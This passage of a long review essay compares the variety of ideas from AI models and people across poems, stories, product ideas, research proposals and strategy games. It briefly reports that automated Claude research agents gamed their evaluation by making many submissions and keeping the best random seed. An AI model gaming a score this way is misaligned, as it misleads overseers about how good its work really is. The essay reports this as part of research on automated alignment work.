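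(The same paper credits Xu and colleagues with finding a gap in plot variety of "7 to 9 times". Their figure is a difference of 7 to 9 percentage points in a measure of pacing: how sharply a story drops back to predictable events after a surprising one.)

### Which kinds of poem vary most

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) is the largest study of wording, covering 1.13 million poems. Matthews and Hamilton had 16 open-weight models write in 15 poetic forms on 248 topics, using prompts written by 19 models so that one prompt's phrasing wouldn't shape all the results. For each pair of poems on the same topic and in the same form, they measured the share of the pair's combined content words that appeared in both poems.

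The models' couplets varied most by this measure, with an average overlap of 0.082, and their haiku varied least, at 0.159. The other forms fell between 0.10 and 0.136. If every poem had ten different content words, two haiku would share between two and three, and two couplets between one and two. Length probably doesn't explain the difference, because a couplet is about as short as a haiku. We don't know whether people would show the same pattern, but human haiku may also overlap a good deal because many are about nature and the seasons.

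Some of the repetition is specific to one family of models. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems by the Gemma models but in no more than 2% of any other model's, and Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Every model, however, used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, so pooling several models would dilute the family-specific wording but do little to make "light" less common.

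Matthews and Hamilton call the models "lazy" because they usually use far fewer words than they can. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words. Yet the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a set of 1,442 published human poems. The human figure is only a rough guide because the published poems are by selected writers and don't match the models' poems in form or topic. Each model also produced about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and tends to cover a larger share of the rhymes.

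### Is it only style?

Ghods, Liu and colleagues argue in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a student project from Princeton, that researchers may be mistaking a recognisable model style for a shortage of ideas. According to a note on the paper, the results point more to flaws in the measures than to any general finding about homogenization.

The researchers first gave four older models, including GPT-4o, writing prompts from Reddit. Human stories were more varied than the models' in both wording and embeddings. For example, 85% of the two-word sequences in the human stories were distinct, against 63% to 73% for the models. The researchers then had each model complete 100 other human stories from the halfway point. This time the embedding scores for people and models overlapped completely. There was also no clear difference when GPT-4o summarised the stories as key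 points before the comparison, and starting 30% or 70% of the way through changed the results little. The researchers suggest that models have a "cold-start problem", which even a little context can fix.

However, people wrote the 100 beginnings, and all of them were different, so a model that continued each one in the most obvious way would still produce 100 different stories. Testing whether context removes the repetition requires a model to continue the same beginning many times. When GPT-4 did this with Kafka's story, its continuations repeatedly had the policeman recommend the second left. In Xu and colleagues' larger test, the models became more likely to repeat the later events of their own stories as they saw more of the plot. Context does help if it differs with every request, but someone who wants a hundred plans for the same project would be describing the same project each time.

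The complaint about embeddings is a good one, and Ghods and colleagues proposed a better test, in which a judge reads three stories by people and models and picks the odd one out. D K and Hatzel's test is similar, and its results are hard to attribute to style. The annotators were told to ignore style and still chose another model's story over a person's 91% of the time. The automated comparison used summaries written by GPT-5, which removed most of the original wording. Xu and colleagues' score is also fairly robust to rewording. When LLaMA-3 paraphrased ten human stories, their scores fell by an average of 4%.

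The evidence is therefore strongest for repeated plots, at least for short stories written from a prompt. Repeated wording is just as clear in the models' output, but the studies of names and poems include only rough comparisons with human writing. The student project includes a better comparison, but only for older models.

### Theme

Theme is harder to separate out because the summaries used for D K and Hatzel's main result combine it with events and outcome. D K and Hatzel also ran a version of the test in which all three stories answered different prompts, which should remove most of the similarity in plot. When the reference was a model's story, GPT-5 still chose the human candidate at most 32% of the time. Something general makes the models' stories alike. It could be theme, but it could instead be tone or style, which GPT-5's instructions for this test also mentioned.

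Human and model stories do seem to differ in tone. Ghods and colleagues scored stories with a tool that rates how positive the vocabulary is. About 30% of the human stories scored as negative, while the models' stories tended to be more positive, even when a person had written the first half. Added context therefore didn't remove every difference.

Better evidence on theme would need readers who agree on what a story means. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had experts classify the main characters of 100 stories in eight ways, such as whether a character stands for an abstract idea or is simply a person in the story. The experts' agreement was only moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

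## Product ideas of higher average quality and less variety

Product ideas are easier to score than stories because researchers can ask potential customers whether they would buy the product. Terwiesch and colleagues did this with 400 ideas for physical products that would sell to college students for $50 or less. Half came from 50 students who competed to produce ideas in a 2021 MBA course, before ChatGPT was released. The other half came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which produced 100 ideas from the same prompt as the students and 100 from a prompt that also included six ideas that had done well in another class.

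Two hundred college-age Americans each rated about 40 ideas on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" (0%) to "definitely would purchase" (100%). A separate panel rated how novel the ideas were compared with products they had seen. Similarity is the mean cosine similarity between ideas in the same set.

| | Students | GPT-4, same prompt | GPT-4, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
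| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas in the top 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Similarity within the set | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

GPT-4 produced 35 of the top 40 ideas, so its ideas were seven times as likely as students' ideas to rank in the top tenth. Its scores were higher across the whole distribution, by about 11 points at the 5th percentile, 6 at the median and 8 at the 90th, so this ratio doesn't imply a special talent for producing outliers. If two sources have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, a gap of about one standard deviation between their averages is enough to produce a seven-to-one ratio in the top tenth.

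The percentages aren't sales forecasts. Under a stricter conversion, they fall to 7.6% for the students' ideas and to 9.4% and 10.5% for GPT-4's. The percentages also depend on the survey. The same 200 student ideas averaged 55.6% with a later panel, which saw them alongside rewritten student ideas instead of GPT-4's own ideas.

### Better pitches or better ideas

In that later survey, Terwiesch and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's ideas scored higher because they were written more persuasively. They had a model rewrite all the student ideas in GPT-4's style, and no rater saw both versions of the same idea. The rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.3). GPT-4's original lead was 6 to 9 points, so writing style explains little of it.

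However, MBA students learn to pitch, so they may have had less to gain from the rewriting than most people. The rewriting prompt also told the model not to add details, while GPT-4's own ideas are full of them. Its "Nightstand Nook", for example, has a wireless charger, a USB hub, a slide-out cup holder and a storage compartment. If buyers were responding to long feature lists, it's debatable whether GPT-4 is better at generating ideas or at pitching them.

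GPT-4's ideas scored only 4 to 5 points lower on novelty, but the difference matters for anyone who wants ideas that are both new and popular. When the researchers split the 400 ideas at the median on both scores, students and GPT-4 each had 48 ideas in the upper half for both. GPT-4 had more ideas that were popular but less novel (74 to 30), and the students had more that were novel but less popular (69 to 34). The two sources were therefore equally good at producing ideas that were both novel and popular, which the top-tenth figure does not show.

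### A less varied set

GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students'. The effect sizes were 4.2 and 4.4 standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. But these figures are inflated, because each idea's score is its average similarity to all the others in its set, and averaging removes most of the differences between ideas. The gap between GPT-4 and the students looks smaller in a cruder comparison. On a two-dimensional map divided into 35 squares, the students' ideas occupied 20 squares and GPT-4's occupied 16.

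To test whether style explained the similarity gap, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all 400 ideas in one neutral voice. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained, so style is not the main cause. However, rewriting preserves product features, so different products that share a feature may still look alike, as Deng and colleagues found.

The study also compared one model with a class of 50 people, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 was less varied than a single student. But GPT-4 had an advantage, because its prompts listed its earlier ideas and asked for different ones. Most of the later models that Terwiesch and colleagues tried were more varied than GPT-4, though no single model matched the students.

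The researchers then measured variety in data from three earlier studies. The ranges in the table cover six ways of prompting the model.

| Task | Human ideas | Model ideas | Human similarity | Model similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems for a circular economy | 54 | 30 per prompting method | 0.254 | 0.448–0.642 |
| Solutions to those problems | 54 | 30 per prompting method | 0.382 | 0.559–0.678 |
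| Consequences of imagined events | 1,781 | 1,710 | 0.112 | 0.270 |
| Unusual uses for an object (GPT-3) | 774 | 781 | 0.172 | 0.190 |

With the product ideas included, similarity was higher for the models than for humans by an average of 0.09, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.14. Two other embedding-based measures also showed higher similarity for the models in all 32 comparisons, but 24 of those come from the circular-economy project and reuse its two small human sets, which makes the agreement less conclusive. The consistency across tasks is still good evidence that the product result wasn't a fluke, although the gap for GPT-3 was tiny on the main measure.

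The data on imagined events come from *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024), which had found GPT-4 more original than 151 people. The same GPT-4 answers were also more alike as a set than the people's.

### The best of many draws

The product study follows *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) in modelling the search for a best idea as a series of random draws from a distribution of quality. The outcome depends on the number of draws, the average and spread of quality, and whether anyone can recognise the best idea. Groups in the 2010 experiment were poor at recognising it.

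In a 2009 draft, Girotra and colleagues show why variation in quality helps by comparing a pool in which every idea scores 5 out of 10 with one in which half score 9 and half score 1. Both average 5, but three random draws from the second pool include a 9 seven times out of eight.

For bell-shaped quality with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent draws is

E[best of N] = μ + σ × m_N

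where m_N is the expected highest value in N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Suppose a narrow source has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, while a broad one has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Draws | Expected best, narrow source | Expected best, broad source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
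| 10 | 67.7 | 65.4 |
| 100 | 72.5 | 75.1 |
| 1,000 | 76.2 | 82.4 |

The broad source overtakes after about 27 draws. Someone who can afford to test ten ideas should use the narrow source, and someone who can screen a thousand should use the broad one. (A quantilizer gains less from a single outstanding draw, because it picks at random from a top fraction.)

"Narrow" here refers only to the spread of quality, which is separate from variety of content. Ten designs for a high-heeled shoe that converts into a flat one could range from elegant to dangerous, while a hundred unrelated gadgets could all be about equally appealing. In the product study, GPT-4's ideas were less varied in content than the students', but their quality had about the same spread. With equal spreads and bell-shaped scores, the source with the higher average stays ahead however many ideas each produces. But a sample of 200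 ideas provides very little information about the one-in-ten-thousand idea, where assuming a bell curve is riskiest.

Low variety of content still hurts the search in two ways. Repeated ideas waste draws, so if a hundred draws from the narrow source contained only 20 different ideas, the expected best would fall from 72.5 to about 69.3. Similar ideas also tend to fail together. If students turn out not to want adjustable stands, a shortlist of only stands is worthless, even if every one did well in the survey.

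### Top people against top models

The product study compared GPT-4 with a class of students, and the most creative people might do better. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, asked 256 people and three chatbots for unusual uses of everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs.

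The title overstates this, since the chatbots' best-answer scores were higher overall than people's. That result held after an *Author Correction* (2024), but a related finding reversed. Giving more answers raised the best score, as the search model predicts, instead of lowering it. In the replication *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, people had better instructions and more time, and the chatbots' lead in best scores was no longer statistically significant, though they still led on average.

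Other early studies had equally mixed results. In *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2025) pooled 115 results from 17 of them and found a small advantage for AI that could have been due to chance.

The best people tend to outscore language models on word-association tests. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which people or models list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Several models beat the average of 100,000 people, but the top half of people had a higher average than any model. The second comparison is lopsided because it sets only the better human lists against all of a model's lists, whereas someone looking for the best answer would select from both.

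In the same data, GPT-4 scored above the human average, but its lists varied very little. "Microscope" appeared in 70% of them, while the word people used most, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) reports a top human score of 0.850 on another association test, against 0.825 for the top model, although leading models matched people in general. In *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), which covers 83 models released since 2024, the top person also beat the top model on a set of five creative tasks. Both results compare top scores, so they depend on how many people took part, just as the quality of the best idea depends on how many are drawn. Larger models may not close the gap quickly, since *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports shrinking gains from size.

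The models do better on practical problems. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 341 ideas from human teams with 4,541 from teams of AI agents, on problems such as plastic waste and staff turnover. Five people rated the ideas without knowing their source, and each idea's score was its novelty multiplied by its usefulness. The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations. The best AI idea scored 0.77 and the best human one 0.48, but the AI teams produced 13 times as many ideas. The top 5% of AI ideas scored above 0.47 and the top 5% of human ideas above 0.31, which is a fairer comparison because these thresholds don't grow with the number of ideas.

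The AI teams' lead came almost entirely from novelty, whereas GPT-4's product ideas were slightly less novel than the students'. Instructions may explain part of the difference, because one of the AI teams' discussion formats included an instruction to put novelty first and the product prompt didn't. Raters in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026) also found models' ideas more original and more worth investing in, but found human ideas more feasible.

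Longer creative work may be different. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (Yang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more original than models in demanding creative writing, but that the models' texts scored higher on effectiveness, which covers qualities such as coherence. The old rule that models do better on average but the best human work beats the best model work still seems to hold for association tests, and perhaps for fiction, but it no longer holds for short practical problems.

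### Whether the missing ideas are worth having

A narrow range of ideas matters less if the ideas outside it are bad. In the product study, student ideas that were farther from GPT-4's nearest idea tended to have lower purchase intent (a correlation of about −0.28). Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that people explore more unusual ideas, which are often less commercially promising.

Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, reached a different conclusion. They scored each human answer by how far it lay from the clusters formed by 120 GPT-5-mini answers, or how poorly it fitted any one cluster. In 8,681 college admissions essays, higher scores were associated with higher creativity ratings (standardised slope 0.33). In about 1,000 solutions to an interpersonal problem, they were associated with greater originality (0.20) but had almost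 no relation to overall quality (0.02) or effectiveness (0.04). None of the study's nine outcomes was clearly worse for answers far from the model's.

Much of the disagreement is probably about what counts as good. Moon and colleagues' positive results are mainly for creativity and originality, and their measures of usefulness show no benefit. Purchase intent may undervalue niche products. A product that a quarter of raters would definitely buy and the rest definitely wouldn't scores 25%, while one that everyone "might or might not" buy scores 50%. A niche product that scores 25%, such as a strap for oversized water bottles, could easily be worth making.

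Even the product data don't justify ignoring the distant ideas, because distance accounted for only 8% of the variation in purchase intent. A model's unusual answers may not replace them. When Moon and colleagues scored human and model answers together, automatic scorers rated the more unusual human answers as more creative in all three tasks. For model answers, the relationship between unusualness and rated creativity was close to zero in two tasks and slightly negative in the third.

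## Research proposals and strategic choices

Research proposals resemble plans more than product ideas or stories do, because they combine a problem, a reason to work on it and a method. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model generate thousands of research ideas and found that few were distinct. We don't know how many of several thousand human ideas on the same topics would have been distinct. Two studies from 2026 use published papers as a human sample of that size.

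### Kinds of contribution

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, started from 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. A language model extracted the core idea of each paper and rewrote it as a motivation and a method. It also identified four to eight earlier papers that the idea seemed to build on. Nine models, given only the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers, then proposed a new idea in the same two-part format.

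The researchers sorted the motivations into seven types according to the gap an idea would fill, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation, a shortage of resources, or unconnected lines of work. The seven types of method include formal derivation, optimisation, building an artefact, and synthesis, which combines existing approaches. GPT-5.4-mini assigned the labels, which closely matched those of two of the researchers on 150 papers, although they had used the same papers to refine the categories.

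| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Effective number of motivation types, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of method types, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

The effective numbers are converted from the paper's entropy scores. For two of the models, the researchers also reduced each idea to one sentence and looked at the main verb. It was "integrate" in 34% of the models' ideas and 2% of the human ones. People were more likely to "replace" a component (9% versus 1%) or "decouple" two mechanisms (2.3% versus 0.2%).

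In automated ratings, research ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were less formulaic and slightly more specific than human ones, but about 35% of their motivations would have to change type to match the human distribution. Reasoning at length before answering made two other models' motivations less varied. The share that were about connecting separate work rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts didn't make their ideas more like people's.

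The task itself probably accounts for some of the difference. Anyone given six abstracts and told to find gaps across them is likely to propose connecting the papers. The human authors had no such instruction, and they could draw on failed experiments, colleagues and available equipment. Chen and colleagues saw the same preference when they tried other wordings, but the task still started from a small set of papers. Peer review may also have removed some human ideas that merely combined existing methods.

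The categories are also very coarse. Two proposals could both connect separate lines of work and have nothing else in common, so the table is evidence that models favour a few kinds of contribution, but it provides little evidence of whether they repeat particular ideas.

### Matching what people went on to publish

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come up with the particular ideas that people have, which is closer to a test of coverage. They had agents search the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025 and write proposals. They then compared the proposals with the 1,136 to 5,188 papers per field that people published between January and August 2026.

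Six models each wrote 300 proposals per field under each of four conditions. In the first and simplest, agents were given only their field. In the second, each agent also received a research topic. In the third, agents received a list of the field's most common tasks and methods. In the fourth, agents were assigned topics and could read proposals from an earlier round.

A language model summarised every paper and proposal in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged which parts each document shared with its closest neighbours. The matching score is the share of human papers' parts that also appear in a nearby proposal, with more weight on parts that rarely match. The variety score is the share of a proposal's parts that appear in none of its neighbours. Scoring the human papers against one another gives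 a baseline for both. The table shows the results for K2 Horizon, the newest of the six models.

| Field | Variety, no topic | Variety, assigned topics | Variety, human papers | Matching, no topic | Matching, assigned topics | Matching, human papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning systems | 48.6% | 82.8% | 85.0% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 13.6% |
| Code generation | 61.0% | 77.0% | 87.4% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 11.3% |
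| World models | 65.7% | 80.5% | 84.3% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| Automated research | 38.4% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 10.5% |

Assigning topics raised the variety of the proposals most of the way to the human level but hardly changed how many human ideas they matched. Across all models, fields and conditions, matching averaged 18% of the human level. A model could therefore score well on variety and still miss most of what people would propose.

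DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals on automated research as there were human papers. Given assigned topics and access to earlier proposals, it covered 3,441 different combinations of task and method, compared with 2,871 in the human papers. But these included only about half of the human combinations, weighted by how often people used them.

The models came closest on what to study and why, and were furthest away on how to do it. One of the 2026 papers is about mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few parts of the network, called experts, process each token, and fetching the right experts from slow memory takes time. The authors retrained the component that selects the experts so that it would favour recently used ones. A proposal from Qwen3.8-27B addressed the same problem by leaving the network unchanged and predicting which experts to fetch early. (Another proposal from the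 same model did include the paper's approach, so that idea was not out of reach.)

The human baseline has some advantages, so the 18% figure doesn't mean that models cover 18% of human research ideas. People writing in 2026 could read one another's new work and react to the same events, while the agents had a library that stopped in 2025. If two groups responded to a model released in March 2026, their papers may match for a reason that no proposal based on the 2025 literature could share. Human proposals written in December 2025 would be a fairer comparison.

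Each human paper could also match any of thousands of others, while the agents had only 300 proposals per set. To address this, Zhong and colleagues had two models write as many proposals as there were human papers, up to 17 times more than before. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so sample size isn't the main explanation for the gap.

The two oldest models matched more human ideas than the four newer ones (26% of the human level against 14%), even though they can't have seen any 2026 papers in training. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest, matched the most but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. Vague proposals may be easier to match. If so, the score partly measures vagueness, and Llama's score overstates how much of the human range the better models cover.

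The expert review also provides evidence on the quality of the ideas that models miss. Eleven reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which were which. Papers that no proposal had matched scored 49 out of 100 overall, and papers that a proposal had matched scored 50. For expected success, the scores were 72 and 69. There is no sign that the missed ideas were worse, although a small difference could have gone undetected with only 48 papers in each group. In the product study, by contrast, the student ideas furthest from GPT-4's tended to have lower purchase intent.

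Proposals that matched no human paper looked weaker. Reviewers gave them 47 for expected success, against 54 for proposals that matched one, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that they are mostly poor directions that people were right to skip. In other words, models miss good human ideas and offer less promising ones, on average, in their place. However, the reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as machine-written, which may have influenced their scores, and the human papers describe projects that had already worked well enough to publish.

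### Teams of automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work in parallel, proposing and carrying out ideas for training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

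Claude sorted every idea the agents tried into one of eleven families of method, such as self-training, data filtering and distillation. At each step, the researchers calculated the entropy of the families that the active agents were using, which would reach its maximum of 3.2 bits if nine agents used nine different families. When the agents had no assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, and the entropy fell sharply. When each agent started with its own broad direction, the entropy stayed higher, and the team improved faster and reached a better final score.

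Each condition had only one team, so some of the difference in scores could be luck. The researchers also didn't measure how varied people's ideas would have been. Nine human researchers who shared a forum and could see one another's results, as these agents did, might have converged on self-training too.

The agents' ideas were less varied, but they scored far higher than the human baseline. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 within five days. The comparison favors the agents because they could make unlimited submissions to the scoring system, and they sometimes exploited this, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. One of their best methods also gave no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a production model. Still, a gap that large is good evidence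 that agents with a narrow set of ideas can outperform people on a problem where every idea gets a score.

A follow-up from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, found that teams of five Claude agents did about as well without a human idea to start from as with one. The teams looked for ways to train ten faults out of small open models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests). The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, then compared thirty runs that began with one of those ideas with thirty that began without one.

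An experiment on jailbreaks compared teams of five agents that had no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each agent, with seven runs of each kind. The teams with five ideas started out more varied, with an effective number of 3.7 families of method, compared with 2.8 for the teams that shared one. That lead disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were down to about 1.3 families, and their scores did not clearly differ.

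This seems to conflict with the April result, but the April agents received broad directions, while the August agents each received one specific idea and permission to drop it. The August comparison is more reliable because it repeated each condition seven times, though the test with five different ideas covered only one of the ten faults.

In most of the August runs, the agents' methods were extremely concentrated. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across the ten faults, how widely the agents explored was not clearly related to how well they did. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. But the agents' method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and people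 couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

Rerunning an automated research project from scratch may not produce new ideas. When one group reran two of its projects in 2026, the agents arrived at the same strategies and made the same mistakes. One project asked for evidence that Claude had influenced the opinions of AI safety researchers. Both times, the agents calculated how much of a popular testing framework Claude had written and used this as their main evidence, even though the second run used a different Claude model. Two projects are a small sample, but if they are typical, running the same search ten times would add much less variety than hiring ten research groups.

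Some narrowing is sensible in a search that has feedback. These agents could see which methods scored well, and a team that has found a good method should spend less time on the alternatives. On jailbreaks, for example, the August agents switched from imitating example answers to preference optimisation once it scored better. But feedback doesn't explain all of the narrowing. In the April project, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and the pool was already skewed towards self-training. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Generating ideas before testing any of them is the closer parallel to an agent that draws a batch of plans from an imitator and only then scores them.

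### Choices in games

Games offer far fewer options than research does, but people and models can play by identical rules, and nobody has to judge whether two moves are the same. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated race between two AI companies. In each round, both players choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and gives a larger immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

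The researchers compared the first five rounds played by 340 people with those played by 60 players from each of seven models. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play. The human players showed all eleven, while all the Claude Opus 5 players fell into two and 95% of the GPT-5-nano players fell into three. Similar averages could hide these differences. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time and people 56%, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of the eleven patterns.

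These counts probably overstate the gap, partly because the human sample was more than five times as large as each model's. The models also played against copies of themselves, and the patterns include the opponent's moves, so a model's consistent habits reduce variety in both players' moves. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was lowest and almost never when it was highest, which is a reasonable response to the rules, though people are much less consistent.

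GPT-5.4-nano was an exception in a second analysis, which sorted the human players into four broad types and assigned the models' players to the nearest type. Its effective number of types was 2.9, about the same as people's 2.8, whereas Claude Opus 5's was 1.9. It's hard to know whether GPT-5.4-nano was using several strategies or just playing erratically. When Pham and colleagues quizzed another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't report results from this quiz for the seven models in the comparison.

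In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) looked at how many steps ahead players reason. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. According to level-k theory, a level-0 player has no strategy and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player expects this and guesses 33.3, a level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and guesses 22.2, and higher-level players guess closer to zero. In published experiments, people's guesses average about 37 but are spread over several levels.

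Teo ran six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, and each concentrated its guesses on one or two numbers. The largest guessed 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have started from the top of the range instead of the middle. In a second game, about contributing to a shared fund, a higher temperature spread the choices more widely around a single peak but didn't produce the mixture of strategies found among people.

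Pooling models with different sizes and settings worked better, raising a measure of spread from 0.109 for a single configuration to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. But a similar spread doesn't necessarily mean similar strategies, and the study is a single-author draft using a family of models from 2024. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) likewise classed 92% to 100% of each model's agents in a resource-sharing game as one cooperative type, though the game gave nobody a reason to free-ride.

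These games are a limited substitute for open-ended planning because the rules list every option. Five rounds of Safe or Unsafe allow each player only 32 sequences of moves. A model that keeps choosing Safe still has Unsafe as an option, and a change of instructions is enough to make it switch. When Pham and colleagues changed the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

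Someone planning a research project or a business isn't given a list of options, so they can miss a good one by never thinking of it. The two-button games can't test for that, but they do test whether a model chooses among known options as often as people do. Most of these models don't, so an imitator built on one of them could get the frequencies of human plans badly wrong even if it could produce every plan.

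## Whether different models give the same answers

If one model misses most of the plans people would make, pooling answers from several models can help, but only if the models miss different things. Teo's mixture of Qwen models spread its choices almost as widely as people did. However, *Artificial Hivemind* presents evidence that different models often miss the same things.

### Answers to real requests

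Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a motto for a self-help page or a short description of a range of iPhone cases. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times. For each model and request, the researchers averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers. This average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 44%. Answers paired at random from the whole collection had an average similarity between 0.1 and 0.2.

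Answers from different models were nearly as similar as answers from the same model. The average similarity between two models ranged from about 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max at the upper end. Qwen-Max and the related model Qwen-Plus both produced the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from unrelated companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in product descriptions.

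Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would have come from one model.

### What survives the critique

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a critique that used new answers and some of the original ones. They accept the similarity scores but dispute what the scores mean.

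Their most straightforward objection is to the claim that the metaphors about time form two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. That claim came from a two-dimensional plot. When the critics plotted 2,150 of the original team's answers the same way, the two dimensions captured less than a fifth of the variation. They also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. Clustering programs found more than two groups at most settings, although coarse settings produced two.

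So the two-cluster description is wrong, but correcting it makes the models look more alike, because nearly all the answers are in the river group. Of the newer answers, 80.5% mention a river. Less common images include a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, and most of these come from a few models that offer several metaphors to choose from. Of the 37 images in the newer answers, 26 never appear in an answer that uses only one metaphor.

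Of the twelve topics for which the critics collected metaphors, time also had the least variety within models, so the example makes convergence look stronger than it typically is.

The objection to the 0.8 threshold matters more because it applies to all 100 requests. Among pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt, 20% scored above the threshold when a language model had sorted the ideas, and 32% when a clustering program had. Two answers with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, could therefore score above 0.8. The averages between models are even harder to interpret, because the lowest, 0.71, is about the median for pairs of answers with different ideas.

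The figure of eight models is well short of complete mixing, since 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. It also lacks a human baseline, because nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

Even so, some of the effect remains. In the original data, 61% of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas (20% and 32%), though the comparison is rough because the 61% may be a share of averages over whole sets of answers, while the other figures are shares of individual pairs. The newer models the critics tested had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, so there is no sign that the repetition disappeared with later releases.

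Jiang and colleagues posted a revised text on 6 October 2026. In the captions, they now refer to "visually prominent regions" and rightly acknowledge that the comparison is "not a matched baseline". The original study is good evidence that models repeat themselves and one another on real requests, but it can't show that people would do so less.

### Comparisons with people

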